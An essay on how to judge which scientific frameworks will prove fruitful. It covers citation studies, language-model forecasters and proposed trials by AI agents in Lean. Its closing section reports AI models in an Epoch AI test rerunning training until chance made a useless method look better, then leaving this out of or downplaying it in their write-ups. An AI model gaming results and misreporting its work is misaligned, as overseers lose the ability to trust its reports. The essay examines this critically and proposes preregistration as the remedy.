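A simpler question is which signs scientists mention. In December 2019, for *Theoretical Virtues in Scientific Practice*, the philosopher Moti Mizrahi searched the JSTOR archive of journals and books for words that express a theoretical virtue, such as "simple" or "consistent", within ten words of "theory", "hypothesis" or "model". For fruitfulness he used "fruitful", "fertile", "fecund" and "predictive", with their variants. He covered nine subjects from physics to sociology and calculated, for example, what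 share of the physics publications containing "theory" also had a word for simplicity nearby.

Scientists rarely mentioned any of the virtues. Accuracy, consistency and simplicity were the most common overall. Near "theory", simplicity was the most common in physics (19%), chemistry (10%) and astronomy (6%), and consistency was the most common in psychology (6%). The figures were higher near "model", where simplicity reached 26% in physics and accuracy 23% in astronomy. Fruitfulness was not the most common virtue in any of the nine subjects, even though Mizrahi counted "predictive" towards it.

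Mizrahi takes low counts as some evidence against the view that the virtues guide scientists, but the evidence is weak. A physicist can choose a theory because it suggests good experiments, then describe the experiments without naming the virtue. The searches also pick up irrelevant uses, since "fertile" in a botany paper may well describe a plant. Even a perfect count of what scientists praise would not show whether the theories they praised did well.

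### Papers that wake up late

Researchers know much more about delayed recognition, in which few people use or cite a work for a long time before it becomes widely used. In *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) studied 22 million papers from the natural and social sciences over more than a century. Earlier researchers had counted a paper as a "sleeping beauty" only if it passed an arbitrary threshold, such as ten years with hardly any citations. Ke and colleagues instead gave every paper a score, the beauty coefficient.

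To find it, draw a straight line on a graph of the paper's yearly citations, from the year of publication to the year with the most citations. If cₜ is the number of citations in year t and ℓₜ is the height of the line in that year, then

B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ)

where the sum runs from publication to the peak. Each year in which the paper falls short of the line adds to the score. Dividing by cₜ makes a shortfall count for less if the paper already had a fair number of citations that year, and the 1 prevents division by zero. The table shows four invented papers that all peak at 20 citations a year.

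| Citations before the peak | Year of the peak | B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two more each year, starting from none | 10 | 0 |
| Five every year | 10 | 13.5 |
| None | 10 | 90 |
| None | 20 | 190 |

The real scores range from slightly below zero to 11,600. The highest belongs to a 1906 paper by Herbert Freundlich on how substances in solution stick to surfaces, which began to attract many citations in 2002. Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen's 1935 paper on whether quantum mechanics is complete ranks fourteenth, with an awakening in 1994. No gap in the scores separates sleeping beauties from ordinary papers. Chance does not explain the high scores, because when Ke and colleagues randomly shuffled the citations among physics papers, keeping them in chronological order, no score exceeded 30, while some real physics papers scored over 1,700.

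Estimates of how common delayed recognition is depend on where one draws the line, since there is no natural cutoff. *Identifying “hot papers” and papers with “delayed recognition” in large-scale datasets* cites an earlier estimate that 1.3 papers in 10,000 are neglected at first and highly cited later. Miura, Asatani and Sakata (2021), in *Large-scale analysis of delayed recognition using sleeping beauty and the prince*, found 36,847 sleeping beauties in a database going back to 1970, but they defined these as the 1% with the highest beauty coefficients among the most highly cited 5% of papers. These papers waited 27.9 years for recognition on average, about half the period the database covered. With the last twenty years of data removed, the average was 16 years. A longer record would presumably have given a longer average.

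Many long-neglected papers start to attract citations when another field discovers them. Among the 1,000 papers with the highest scores for delayed recognition in Ke and colleagues' study, about 80% got at least three quarters of their citations from outside their own discipline. Hardly anyone noticed Wayne Zachary's 1977 study of a small social network for about thirty years, until researchers developing methods for finding communities in networks adopted that network as a standard test case.

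Miura and colleagues found a rather different pattern. The "prince", the paper that did most to draw attention to a sleeper, came from the sleeper's own field in 71% of cases, compared with 62% for ordinary citations. The two studies define fields differently and measure different things, since a paper can be rediscovered within its own field and then used mostly outside it. Either way, an evaluator who asks only people in a framework's own field may miss most of its eventual users.

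Sometimes a paper's citations rise for reasons that have nothing to do with research. One study of how the SARS virus affects the brainstems of mice had 26 citations up to 2019 and 306 soon afterwards because of the COVID-19 pandemic, which nobody could have predicted from the paper.

A paper's ideas can also be in wide use long before the paper itself is widely cited. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on fitting lines and planes to points has an awakening date of 2002, yet statisticians had been using its method, now known as principal component analysis, for decades. Late citations therefore exaggerate how long some frameworks went unused. Whether a paper counts as discovered late also depends on who is citing it. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) calculated one beauty coefficient for each paper from citations in other papers and another from citations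 in patents. The two had a correlation of only 0.09, so the papers that inventors discovered late were mostly not the ones that scientists discovered late.

Nobody has found a way to predict which neglected papers will "wake up" and start to be cited often. According to Ke and colleagues, the existing models of citation growth all imply that a paper either starts to collect citations early or never collects many. Miura and colleagues checked whether the citation that wakes a sleeper is more likely than an ordinary one to connect fields that rarely cite each other, and found no useful difference. Long neglect is a bad sign on average, however. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* reports that for papers with almost no citations, the chance of waking falls rapidly as the sleep gets longer.

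Some works may become important only in combination. *Delayed Recognition* applies the beauty coefficient to pairs of papers that authors began to cite together only after a long delay and finds 1,196 such pairs with scores from 34 to 1,679.

Half of the data Meehl's programme needs is now easy to get, if citations are an acceptable measure of success. The open database *SciSciNet* gives beauty coefficients for 52.7 million journal articles. It does not record whether an article unified two subjects or solved an old problem in its first five years, so somebody would have to read the articles to find that out.

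### The failures nobody counted

Studying only successes leads to selection bias because it leaves out the failures that looked the same early on. Suppose that 1 framework in 100 proves fruitful, and that an early sign appears in 80% of the fruitful ones and 10% of the rest. Among 10,000 frameworks, 80 of the 100 fruitful ones would show the sign, as would 990 of the other 9,900. Of the 1,070 frameworks with the sign, only about 7.5% would be fruitful.

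A historian who studies only the 100 successes could mistake a worthless sign for an excellent guide. The sign would appear in 80 of them in either case, as the next table shows.

| Share of unfruitful frameworks with the sign | Number with the sign | Chance that a framework with the sign is fruitful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 7,920 | 1% |
| 10% | 990 | 7.5% |
| 1% | 99 | 45% |

In the middle row, the sign raises the chance that a framework is fruitful from 1% to 7.5%, and its absence lowers the chance to about 0.2%. But more than nine in ten of the frameworks that show the sign will still prove unfruitful. A second sign with the same rates would raise the chance to 39% if it were independent of the first among both fruitful and unfruitful frameworks, but it would add nothing if the two always occurred together. Unification and solved problems surely overlap, as they did in Wantzel's proof,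 but nobody knows by how much.

To estimate the true rates, researchers would need a list of frameworks made when they were new. *Mathematical Reviews*, a journal that has summarised new mathematical papers since 1940, would be a better source than textbooks and histories, which leave out most of the failures. A researcher could draw a random sample of the 1950 papers that introduce a new set of definitions and follow each one for fifty years. This would miss frameworks that never got into print, so rejected manuscripts and unpublished theses would help too.

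If 1 framework in 100 is fruitful, a random sample of 1,000 will include only about ten successes, too few to measure anything well. It would be more efficient to sample successes and failures separately, say 100 of each, and estimate the overall share of successes from a wider survey. With the rates above, the statistical error would be about 8 percentage points for the successes and 6 for the failures. The error for the successes would only move the 7.5% to somewhere between 6.8% and 8.2%, but the error for the failures could move it to anywhere from 5% to 17%. Researchers should therefore study many more failures than successes, the opposite of what historians usually do.

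The people who score the early signs should see only documents from a framework's first few years and not know how it turned out. That is impossible with Shannon or Nash, because scorers would recognize the names and know the outcome. It could work for the hundreds of minor frameworks that few people remember, which is another reason to prefer Meehl's small theories to the famous ones.

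## Can language models forecast which ideas will matter?

Meehl wanted statistics to weigh the early signs, but people would still have had to score each sign by hand. A language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text, can read the papers and identify signs on its own. In 2026 several groups trained models to forecast which research would succeed, and others compared models' research choices with those of scientists. The trained models did well, but on forecasts much easier than judging a new framework.

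### Guessing the more cited paper

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, started from 2.1 million preprints published up to 2024. They matched papers from the same subfield and about the same date, and kept 720,341 pairs in which one had clearly more citations. They then trained a language model to read both titles, abstracts and dates, write out its reasoning and predict which paper had more citations, rewarding it for each correct answer.

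Models often favour whichever option comes first, so the researchers asked every question twice, with the order reversed, and counted a pair as correct only if the model was right both times. Random guessing scores 25% under this rule. On 1,000 test pairs, training raised the score of a 30-billion-parameter model from 69.7% to 82.7%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, without this training, scored 81.6%, doing better than the trained model in computer science and worse in mathematics and physics.

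All those papers came out before 2025, so a model could have read about the famous ones. The researchers therefore also tested the trained model on 904 pairs of papers from 2025, with citations counted in July 2026, and it scored 83.1%. Some of those papers predate the model's release in July 2025. The 194 pairs from September to December came out too late to be in its original training data, and on these it scored 81.4%, against 69.6% for the untrained version. The untrained version had scored almost the same on the older papers, so memory probably explains little of these results.

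There may be a subtler leak. The training papers end in 2024, but their citation counts apparently date from December 2025, so the model could have learned which topics researchers were citing in the year the test papers appeared. A forecaster working at the start of 2025 would not have known that.

Some of the skill carried over to other fields. A version trained only on computer science gained 6.7 points across all fields, about half the gain from training on every field. Author fame cannot fully explain the gains, since training still helped when both papers in a pair came from the same professor.

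### Benchmark winners and rewarded ideas

Citations partly measure attention. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, used benchmark scores instead. From public leaderboards for language-processing tasks, they built 11,488 pairs of methods and described each method without its name, date or results. A model had to pick the method that had scored higher. Under the same two-order rule, a model with 8 billion parameters scored 20.1% before training and 77.1% after it, while GPT-5 scored 61.1%. Since the smaller model did no better than chance before training, it probably had not memorized the leaderboards.

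The advantage nearly vanished on 705 pairs from other subjects, such as speech synthesis, where the best trained version scored 49.1% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. It was larger on another group's test set, at 67.5% against 51.4% for that group's own system. Most of the trained versions also favoured newer methods on the easiest pairs. One gave "more recent" as a reason for its choices, although the descriptions contained no dates. Newer methods usually beat older ones on a leaderboard, so a model can earn points by guessing a method's age without judging the idea.

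In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) sorted about 100,000 computer science papers from 2010 to 2024 into five classes by citations per year, from almost none to 40 or more. They trained a model to predict a paper's class from its goal and main idea. It was right 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5 and about 20% for guessing. They then used its predictions to train a second model to propose ideas, rewarding those that the first model would place in a high class.

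Three OpenAI models compared these ideas with the ones in the real papers. By majority vote, they judged 51.7% of the ideas impactful, up from 30.7% before training. But the judges disagreed widely, with GPT-4.1 approving 81.8% and GPT-5.1 only 19.9%. Nobody carried out any of the ideas, yet the description of one, a system for detecting faked faces, included the claim that it achieves state-of-the-art results on two benchmarks.

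### What researchers did next

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested in *IdeaTaste* whether models choose the research that scientists choose. They gave AI agents the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025, had them write over 90,000 research proposals, and compared these with papers published between January and August 2026. As a human benchmark, they measured how closely the 2026 papers resembled one another. The proposals' resemblance to the papers was about 26% of that level in the literature cited and 18% in the ideas. The agents often chose the same problems as the researchers but hardly ever the same approach, and writing up to 17 times as many proposals helped little.

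Four of the six models might have seen the 2026 papers in training, but the two older models, which could not have, matched more of the human ideas, so leakage did not inflate the results. It is less clear whether a good proposal should match human ideas at all, since Llama 4 Scout matched the most but expert reviewers gave its proposals the lowest ratings.

Eleven reviewers scored 192 documents, half of them proposals and half 2026 papers, without being told which were which. On a 100-point scale, the proposals scored 4 points lower for presentation and 20 points lower for expected success. Proposals that matched no human paper had the lowest expected success, and Zhong and colleagues conclude that these were weaker directions, not overlooked opportunities. That is probably right on average, but the review was only partly blind, since reviewers labelled the proposals as AI-written 86% of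 the time. The reviewers' scores for expected success are also forecasts. A framework far ahead of its time would match nothing its field published that year, and reviewers might score it poorly too.

*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) sets a smaller task, choosing a project's next step. Its 80 questions, drawn from 19 machine-learning papers, each describe a project's goal and results and offer two next steps, one recommended by the project's authors and one taken from a similar paper. Each question was asked with the options in both orders, and the eight models chose the authors' step both times on 45.0% to 67.5% of questions. Always choosing the step that most resembled the project's description would have scored 80%.

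The step the authors did not take may be the better one, so disagreeing with them is not necessarily a mistake. In a small pilot, people chose the authors' step in 61.1% of their 95 definite answers, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Trehan and Chopra avoided using citations as a standard because citations take years to accumulate and partly reflect the visibility of authors and laboratories.

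The five experiments differ most in how far ahead they looked and how they kept the answer from the model.

| Experiment | Correct answer | Time from idea to answer | Protection against leakage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tong and colleagues | The more cited paper | 7 to 19 months for the 2025 papers, longer for older ones | Some test papers newer than the model |
| Mule and colleagues | The method with the higher score | None, as the results were already out | Names and results removed, and no idea in both training and test sets |
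| Kale and colleagues | Citations per year | 1 to 16 years | Results removed, but training and test papers from the same years |
| Zhong and colleagues | Papers from the same field | Up to 8 months | Literature frozen at the end of 2025, and two models older than that |
| Trehan and Chopra | The authors' own plan | None | Papers newer than the models' stated cut-offs |

Tong et al. and Kale et al. both included papers that had been collecting citations for more than a decade. But neither tested a forecast that far ahead, because their models had learned how each topic turned out by training on other papers from the same years.

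### From papers to frameworks

Tong and colleagues define a paper's impact as all the citations it will ever receive, but they can train their model only on the citations it has received so far. Suppose one paper gets 10 citations a year for ten years and then none, while another gets none for ten years and then 20 a year. The first is ahead until year fifteen, and the second is ahead after that. A model trained on counts from year five would learn to rank the second paper lower. The researchers acknowledge this weakness. It matters more for frameworks than for most papers, given how long Nash's 1950 note went almost uncited.

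Fruitful frameworks are also rare, so even a good judge would rank many failures above them. Suppose a judge prefers a fruitful framework to an unfruitful one in 80% of comparisons, roughly the accuracy of the best models on citations. If 1 framework in 100 is fruitful, the judge will on average rank about 20 of the 99 unfruitful ones above it, compared with about 50 by chance. That could save a funder a lot of money, but the funder would still have to support about 20 failures to reach the success. The real accuracy would also be lower, because the tests of those models left out pairs with similar citation counts.

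A model trained on citations may also learn what is fashionable. Tong and colleagues' model correctly predicted which of two papers got more online attention 86.3% of the time, at least as well as it predicted citations. It also correctly predicted which of two conference submissions reviewers rated higher 88.5% of the time, so it may have learned something about quality too. But attention, reviews and early citations all come from the same community at about the same time, and Grassmann's book would have scored poorly with his contemporaries on all three.

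None of these experiments tested the judge on ideas that its community first ignored and later adopted. The evidence is discouraging even for ordinary discoveries. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) bases its conclusion on questions about results published after each model's training data ends.

### Models that stop in 1930

The obvious way to test a language model's forecasts over decades is to ask it about old frameworks, but a model asked today whether Nash's 1950 note will matter was trained on text about his Nobel Prize. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) explores prompts that tell a modern model to ignore what it learned after a certain date. This takes little effort, but the later knowledge is still in the model and can influence its judgment without appearing in the answer.

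Restricting what a model can look up does not solve the problem either, because the model may remember later papers from its training. *IdeaScientist* (2026), a system that proposes research ideas, limited its literature search to papers from before 2026. The paper also tested five models' recall of ten later papers and found none that was reliable, but it still lists the models' memory as a limitation. Memory can matter a good deal. In *InquiTree* (2026), a test of AI agents on tasks drawn from 30 papers, every model but one did worse on papers published after its training data ended.

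Even a model's knowledge cutoff is uncertain. *LLMLagBench* (2025) lists a developer-stated cutoff of January 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4, while the model's own answer is April 2024.

The alternative is to train a model only on text from before a chosen date. Several groups have done this:

- Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a model with 13 billion parameters trained on English text from before 1931.
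- *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) presents a model with about 7 billion parameters, along with a set of 2,344 dated events for checking what it knows.
- *GPT-1905* has read about Planck's early work but not about special relativity.
- *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on a similar Polish model, mentions Ranke-4B, with versions ending between 1913 and 1946, and ChronoGPT, with one version for each year from 1999 to 2024.

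*Lüshi-1840* (2026) notes that finance researchers use models with yearly cut-offs so that their forecasts of past events do not benefit from hindsight. Levine and colleagues suggest asking whether a model like theirs could arrive at later discoveries, such as Turing machines (1936). They report no such test, and it is unclear whether anyone has used a date-limited model to judge new scientific ideas.

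Later information also gets into these models. The 13-billion-parameter model can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, despite a filter meant to remove later documents. The filter misses some books that carry the wrong date and others that have a modern introduction or footnotes. Levine and colleagues also used a modern model, Claude, to train theirs to hold a conversation, which brought in some modern habits.

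### How a fair back-test would run

Researchers could run Meehl's test on past cases, with a language model whose training text ends in 1946 in place of the human scorers. The model would read only the early documents on a random sample of frameworks from, say, 1947 to 1955 and rank the frameworks. The researchers would then compare its ranking with how much people had used each framework by 2000.

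The model would first need training as a judge, and that training data would also have to predate 1946. Researchers could show it frameworks from 1880 to 1910 and reward it for picking those still in use in 1940. This would resemble the method of Tong and colleagues, but the judge would forecast decades ahead instead of months.

Researchers could check for leaks by asking the trained model about events after 1946, but a model might fail questions about the Korean War even if its training data included a modern introduction to game theory. A more direct check is whether the model gives "equilibrium" an unusually high probability after "Nash". If it does, the answer has leaked into the training data.

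The model's score would mean little without others to compare it with. One comparison is a simple rule, such as choosing the framework with more early citations or the more famous author. Another is a model of the same size trained on modern text, which Levine and colleagues built for their own tests. If the modern model did much better on the famous frameworks but no better on the obscure ones, its advantage on the famous ones would be a rough measure of hindsight.

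The sample would also have to be fairly large. If a judge picks the fruitful framework in 60% of 100 pairs, the margin over guessing is only about twice the standard error. With 400 pairs, it is four times.

The worst difficulty is that date-limited models are still weak. Levine and colleagues found that training on scanned books gave only 30% of the performance of training on human transcriptions with the same amount of computing, because the scans contain so many errors. Given examples of computer programs, their model could write only very simple ones. Such a model probably could not follow Nash's proof, so if it failed to see the promise of his work, that would not mean nobody could have seen it in 1950. The test would need separate questions to check that the model understood the work it was judging.

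Better scans and more text will help, but the supply of old text is limited. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect over a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which is far less capable than the best models of 2026. A model trained on text through 1999 would have cleaner text and more of it, and researchers could compare its judgments with about 25 years of results. That period would be long enough to catch many cases of delayed recognition, though not one as long as Grassmann's.

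## Can trials by many AI agents stand in for decades of use?

Researchers could give a new framework to a few hundred AI agents and count the problems the agents solve with it, rather than forecast whether people will use it. These agents are programs that can pursue a task for hours or days without help. If a month of their work could replace thirty years of scattered use, an evaluator would have a track record to judge while the framework was still new. Whether it can depends on what happens during those thirty years.

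### What filled the decades

Mathematicians took about five years to prove Shannon's theorems rigorously. Nash equilibrium needed supporting concepts, such as Harsanyi's types. Gallager's codes needed faster computers, and Grassmann's algebra needed readers with problems it could help solve.

Agents would shorten these delays by very different amounts. Suppose a framework takes forty years to catch on, with five spent on proofs, fifteen on inventing supporting concepts, ten on waiting for computers or data, and ten on waiting for a community to change its questions. If agents prove theorems a hundred times faster than people and invent concepts three times faster, but don't shorten the last two delays, the total falls to about 25 years. These figures are only illustrative, and real delays overlap, but faster proofs alone would not reduce decades to weeks.

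Agents could also add workers to a framework that few people are studying, even if each agent were no faster than a person. The refinements of Nash equilibrium came late partly because few people were working on them. Agents will work on an unfashionable framework for as long as somebody pays for the computing.

The other two delays are harder to shorten. Agents can use only the computers that exist, and testing a framework's claims about how people behave still requires observing people. Agents are also poorly placed to change a community's questions, because they learned those questions from the community's writing. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a coding agent chose its own research questions and wrote five papers. AI reviewers rated the papers roughly good enough for a workshop but not for a main conference, and gave them low ratings for novelty and generality.

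### Proofs in weeks

By late 2026, there was strong evidence that AI agents could formalize very long proofs. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how staff at Axiom Math, an AI company, directed dozens of agents to translate the classification of finite simple groups into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The classification lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and about 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof in some 15,000 pages. The agents produced 43.1 million lines in 24 days. The project resolved 34 noteworthy discrepancies with the published arguments and produced one new result in group theory. The AI company Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, including 29,500 intermediate theorems.

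In both projects the agents started from concepts that people had invented. In 1954 Richard Brauer proposed identifying simple groups by studying the symmetries that undo themselves when repeated and the symmetries that commute with them, and group theorists spent decades developing the idea. Axiom's agents received a blueprint of the finished proof. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues count 715 papers and books in the project. The 24 days therefore show how long agents need to write out proofs when the concepts and the plan already exist.

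The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is a stronger case because there was no human proof to translate. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, written in about 17 million lines of Lean. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein ran four checks on it and found no errors (Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). According to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, the final argument makes up only 6.6% of the code (Jay (2026), *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*). The rest builds the tools the argument needs, many of them established theories that Lean's library lacked.

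Mathematicians often spend years simplifying a long proof. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines that proves the same five statements. The large reduction came from rewriting the proof, as deleting unused code had removed far less. Jay reports that automated tools could remove only about 8%, and Dehaye (2026) reports in *News from the front lines of AI disruption* that the wider Lean community had cut the original by about a fifth.

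Understanding is still slow. Torres (2026) points out in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the checks show the code proves the hypothesis but do not explain the proof. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, still rests on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. Mathematicians can already rely on the theorem, but they cannot easily use the ideas behind it elsewhere until somebody understands them.

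### A trial with three groups

Since agents can prove so much so quickly, researchers could test a new framework with a controlled trial. The design below is a proposal.

1. People with no stake in the framework collect a large pool of problems from several fields and state them in Lean, using established definitions. After the framework's author has submitted a final version, they draw 200 of the problems at random.
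2. They set up three groups of agents that run on the same model and have the same computing budget for each problem. One group has only Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean. Another has Mathlib and the new framework. The third has Mathlib and a rival framework that is equally unfamiliar and comes with a similar amount of documentation.
3. Every group attempts every problem several times. A problem counts as solved if a program accepts the proof.
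4. The researchers compare the groups problem by problem, on the number solved and on the length of the shortest accepted proof.

Suppose the agents with the new framework solve 90 problems, those with the rival solve 85 and those with Mathlib alone solve 70. The comparison between any two groups depends only on the problems that one group solves and the other doesn't.

| Comparison | Solved only with the new framework | Solved only by the other group |
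| --- | --- | --- |
| With Mathlib alone | 30 | 10 |
| With the rival framework | 18 | 13 |

If the framework made no difference, we would expect the 40 problems in the top row to split 20 to 20, with a standard deviation of about 3, so 30 to 10 is strong evidence that the framework helps. But a split of 18 to 13 could easily arise by chance. Without the rival group, a researcher might credit the framework's ideas with a gain that any well-documented set of extra definitions and lemmas would have produced.

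Repeating the attempts makes the result for each problem steadier but does not add problems to the sample, so five attempts at each of 200 problems still give a sample of 200.

Parts of this design are already in use. Lean's public leaderboard for AI systems accepts new problems only after a careful review and verifies solutions automatically. Its problems must be expressible mostly in existing Mathlib definitions, with perhaps a page of extra setup. That rule keeps a problem set neutral, but it puts frameworks whose main achievement is a new question at a disadvantage. Nobody could have put the capacity of a noisy channel on a list of problems in 1947, because Shannon had not yet published the definition. The trial would have suited Nash's framework better. If the pool had included the existence of market-clearing prices, the trial might have revealed within weeks the use that Arrow and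 Debreu found in 1954.

### Counting the lines a definition saves

Proof length gives a second measure, which researchers call compression. If a definition takes 20 lines to write and saves 5 lines in each of 12 proofs, the gain is 12 × 5 − 20 = 40 lines. The lines saved equal the definition's length after four proofs. The concept of a grand number takes one line to define and saves none, so it scores −1.

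A whole framework takes more initial work. Suppose its basic results take 2,000 lines and save 50 lines in each later proof, so that it breaks even at 40 proofs. A trial in which agents solve 30 problems would show a net loss of 500 lines, although after 400 problems the net gain would be 18,000. Researchers should therefore report the length of the initial code and the lines saved per proof separately. They also have to count the code for the tools, which made up more than nine-tenths of the original code for the Riemann hypothesis.

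Line counts depend heavily on style and effort. Sernau's team also wrote a readable edition of the same proof, which has about 300,000 lines, four times as many as the compact one. A difference that large would hide the effect of a framework that shortened proofs by 20%, so the groups in a trial would need the same style rules and the same budget for shortening their proofs.

A large effort to shorten a proof can stall. Dehaye, a mathematician, reports that more than 2,000 further changes to the readable edition in about two days removed only 1.5% of the definitions and theorems the final result depends on, and describes the effort as "stuck in a local minimum". Dehaye had identified a classical identity that seemed to offer a way out, but it did not shorten the proof on its own. Some concepts save work only in combination. For example, two definitions of 20 lines each might save nothing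 separately but together save 10 lines in each of 12 proofs. Testing either definition alone would show a net loss of 20 lines, although the pair saves 120 − 40 = 80. A trial should therefore test the whole framework as well as its parts.

It is an open question whether compression tracks fruitfulness. One test would be to remove an established concept from Mathlib and measure how much longer the agents' proofs become. If compression does track fruitfulness, removing a widely used concept should lengthen proofs far more than removing a forgotten one. However, the agents have learned the famous concepts in training and could reintroduce them under other names.

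### From AM to learned measures of interest

Programs have scored mathematical concepts since the 1970s. Douglas Lenat's 1977 program AM explored elementary set theory and number theory using 243 hand-written rules of thumb, and it rediscovered the prime numbers (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025, *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*). Lenat later attributed much of its success to Lisp, the programming language he used, because small changes to short Lisp programs often produce meaningful mathematics. AM ran out of interesting concepts once it moved beyond the areas where this was true.

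Simon Colton's program HR, from about 2000, used a few general rules to build new concepts from old ones and scored them with simple measures. One measure, comprehensibility, is 1 divided by the number of steps it takes to build the concept. Starting from multiplication, rules of this kind reach the primes in three steps: define "x divides y", count the divisors of each number, and keep the numbers with exactly two. The primes therefore score 1/3. The concept "at least 2" takes one step from "less than or equal to" and scores 1. Another measure, applicability, is the share of known examples that fit the concept. Among the numbers from 1 to 20, the primes score 8/20 = 0.4 and "at least 2" scores 19/20 = 0.95. "At least 2" therefore scores higher than the primes on both measures, although it is the duller concept.

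Tsoukalas and colleagues had a language model write the measure instead. The model proposed small scoring programs, and an evolutionary search kept and varied the best ones. Each program guided a system that built definitions and conjectures for 60 seconds at a time. The program's score was the number of items the system rediscovered from a list of 180 concepts and theorems in a number theory textbook. Starting from basic arithmetic, the system found 4.4 items on average when it chose its steps at random, 8.6 when guided by comprehensibility, the best of HR's measures, and about 24 when guided by the best learned measures.

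One of the best learned measures scored equality so highly that the system produced many redundant or vacuous statements. The reward also covers only what is already in the textbook, so a program that led the system to a valuable new concept would get no reward for it.

Contributors to Mathlib list the main results at the top of each file, and other mathematicians keep lists of famous theorems. In *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026), the mathematician Silvère Gangloff trained a simple statistical model to predict these choices from features such as proof length, the depth of the chain of results beneath the theorem and the number of subfields it draws on. Given a main result and an ordinary theorem from the same subfield, the model ranked the main result higher 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For theorems on the curated lists, the figure was 83%. Adding data on how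 often later proofs used a theorem did not improve the predictions.

The results for definitions were different, and they matter more here because a framework consists largely of definitions. The same features picked out the main definitions only 61% of the time, compared with 55% for a language model asked for its opinion and 68% for data on later use. Gangloff also examined Mathlib's history and found that a definition's form did not predict how much people would use it. Gangloff advises people who build exploring agents to keep a new definition provisionally and judge it by its use. A trial by agents would follow that advice and supply the use within weeks. But even years of real use picked out the main definitions only 68% of the time, and the label records what a file's authors thought important, which may not be what lasted.

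Gangloff also tested whether the model could detect imitations. A language model wrote dull variants of 1,467 theorems that people had singled out, such as special cases and weaker versions. Without clues from the surrounding text, the tested model ranked the real theorem above its variants in 33% of the groups, compared with 21% for guessing. This small advantage did not carry over to kinds of variants that were missing from its training.

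### What a failed trial would mean

Trying out a framework is open-ended work, and agents have been much weaker at such work than at writing proofs. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, with six days each, $3,000 in credits for the AI model, and further credits for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the results as conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

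The logs show that the agents proposed directions close to those of the original authors, then dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of their model credits unspent. When AI reviewers criticised a draft, the agents mostly added caveats. A different model running in different software repeated nearly all of these failures on one of the projects. Two projects are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own favoured answers. But they were confident in their judgments, and the scores were not close to acceptance.

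Agents like these would be poor judges of a framework that takes long practice to use well. Suppose that 1 framework in 100 is fruitful, and that 40% of the fruitful ones pass a trial, along with 2% of the others. Passing then raises the chance that a framework is fruitful from 1% to about 17%, while failing lowers it only to 0.6%. A funder could reasonably act on a success but would learn very little from a failure.

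In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI set a narrower task. It gave two models 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a technique for improving an already trained language model. The target was the gain from a recent human technique that the models had never seen. The best attempt, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of that gain after an adjustment for slower training. Newer models that had probably read about the human technique did better but still fell short of it.

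Such results go out of date quickly. In November 2026, the evaluation group METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a wide range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought this was probably mostly because AI was doing part of the research (summarised in Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Because a failed trial is such weak evidence and agents are improving, it would make sense to store the failed frameworks and try them again with each new generation of agents, much as Grassmann's work had to wait for a new generation of mathematicians.

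### How an AI author could manufacture the signs

An AI system that proposes frameworks has probably read about the signs of fruitfulness that evaluators look for. If its developers reward it for favourable evaluations, it may learn to propose frameworks that show these signs but aren't fruitful.

Both models in Epoch AI's test did something similar. When they could not improve on the baseline, they repeated almost identical training runs until random variation made a useless method look better. Anthropic's Fable 5 said its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's did not mention them at all. Both write-ups also barely acknowledged the earlier work the models had based their methods on.

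Repeating a trial many times and reporting only the best result can make a worthless framework look useful. In the example with 200 problems, about 40 were solved by either the framework's group or the Mathlib group but not both. If the framework were worthless, the difference between the groups' totals would average zero, with a standard deviation of about 6 problems. If an author ran 20 such trials and reported the best one, the framework would appear to solve about 12 extra problems. The remedy is for somebody else to register every trial before it starts and publish all the results. Each trial also needs a newly drawn set of problems, since an author who has seen the old ones can write lemmas to fit them.

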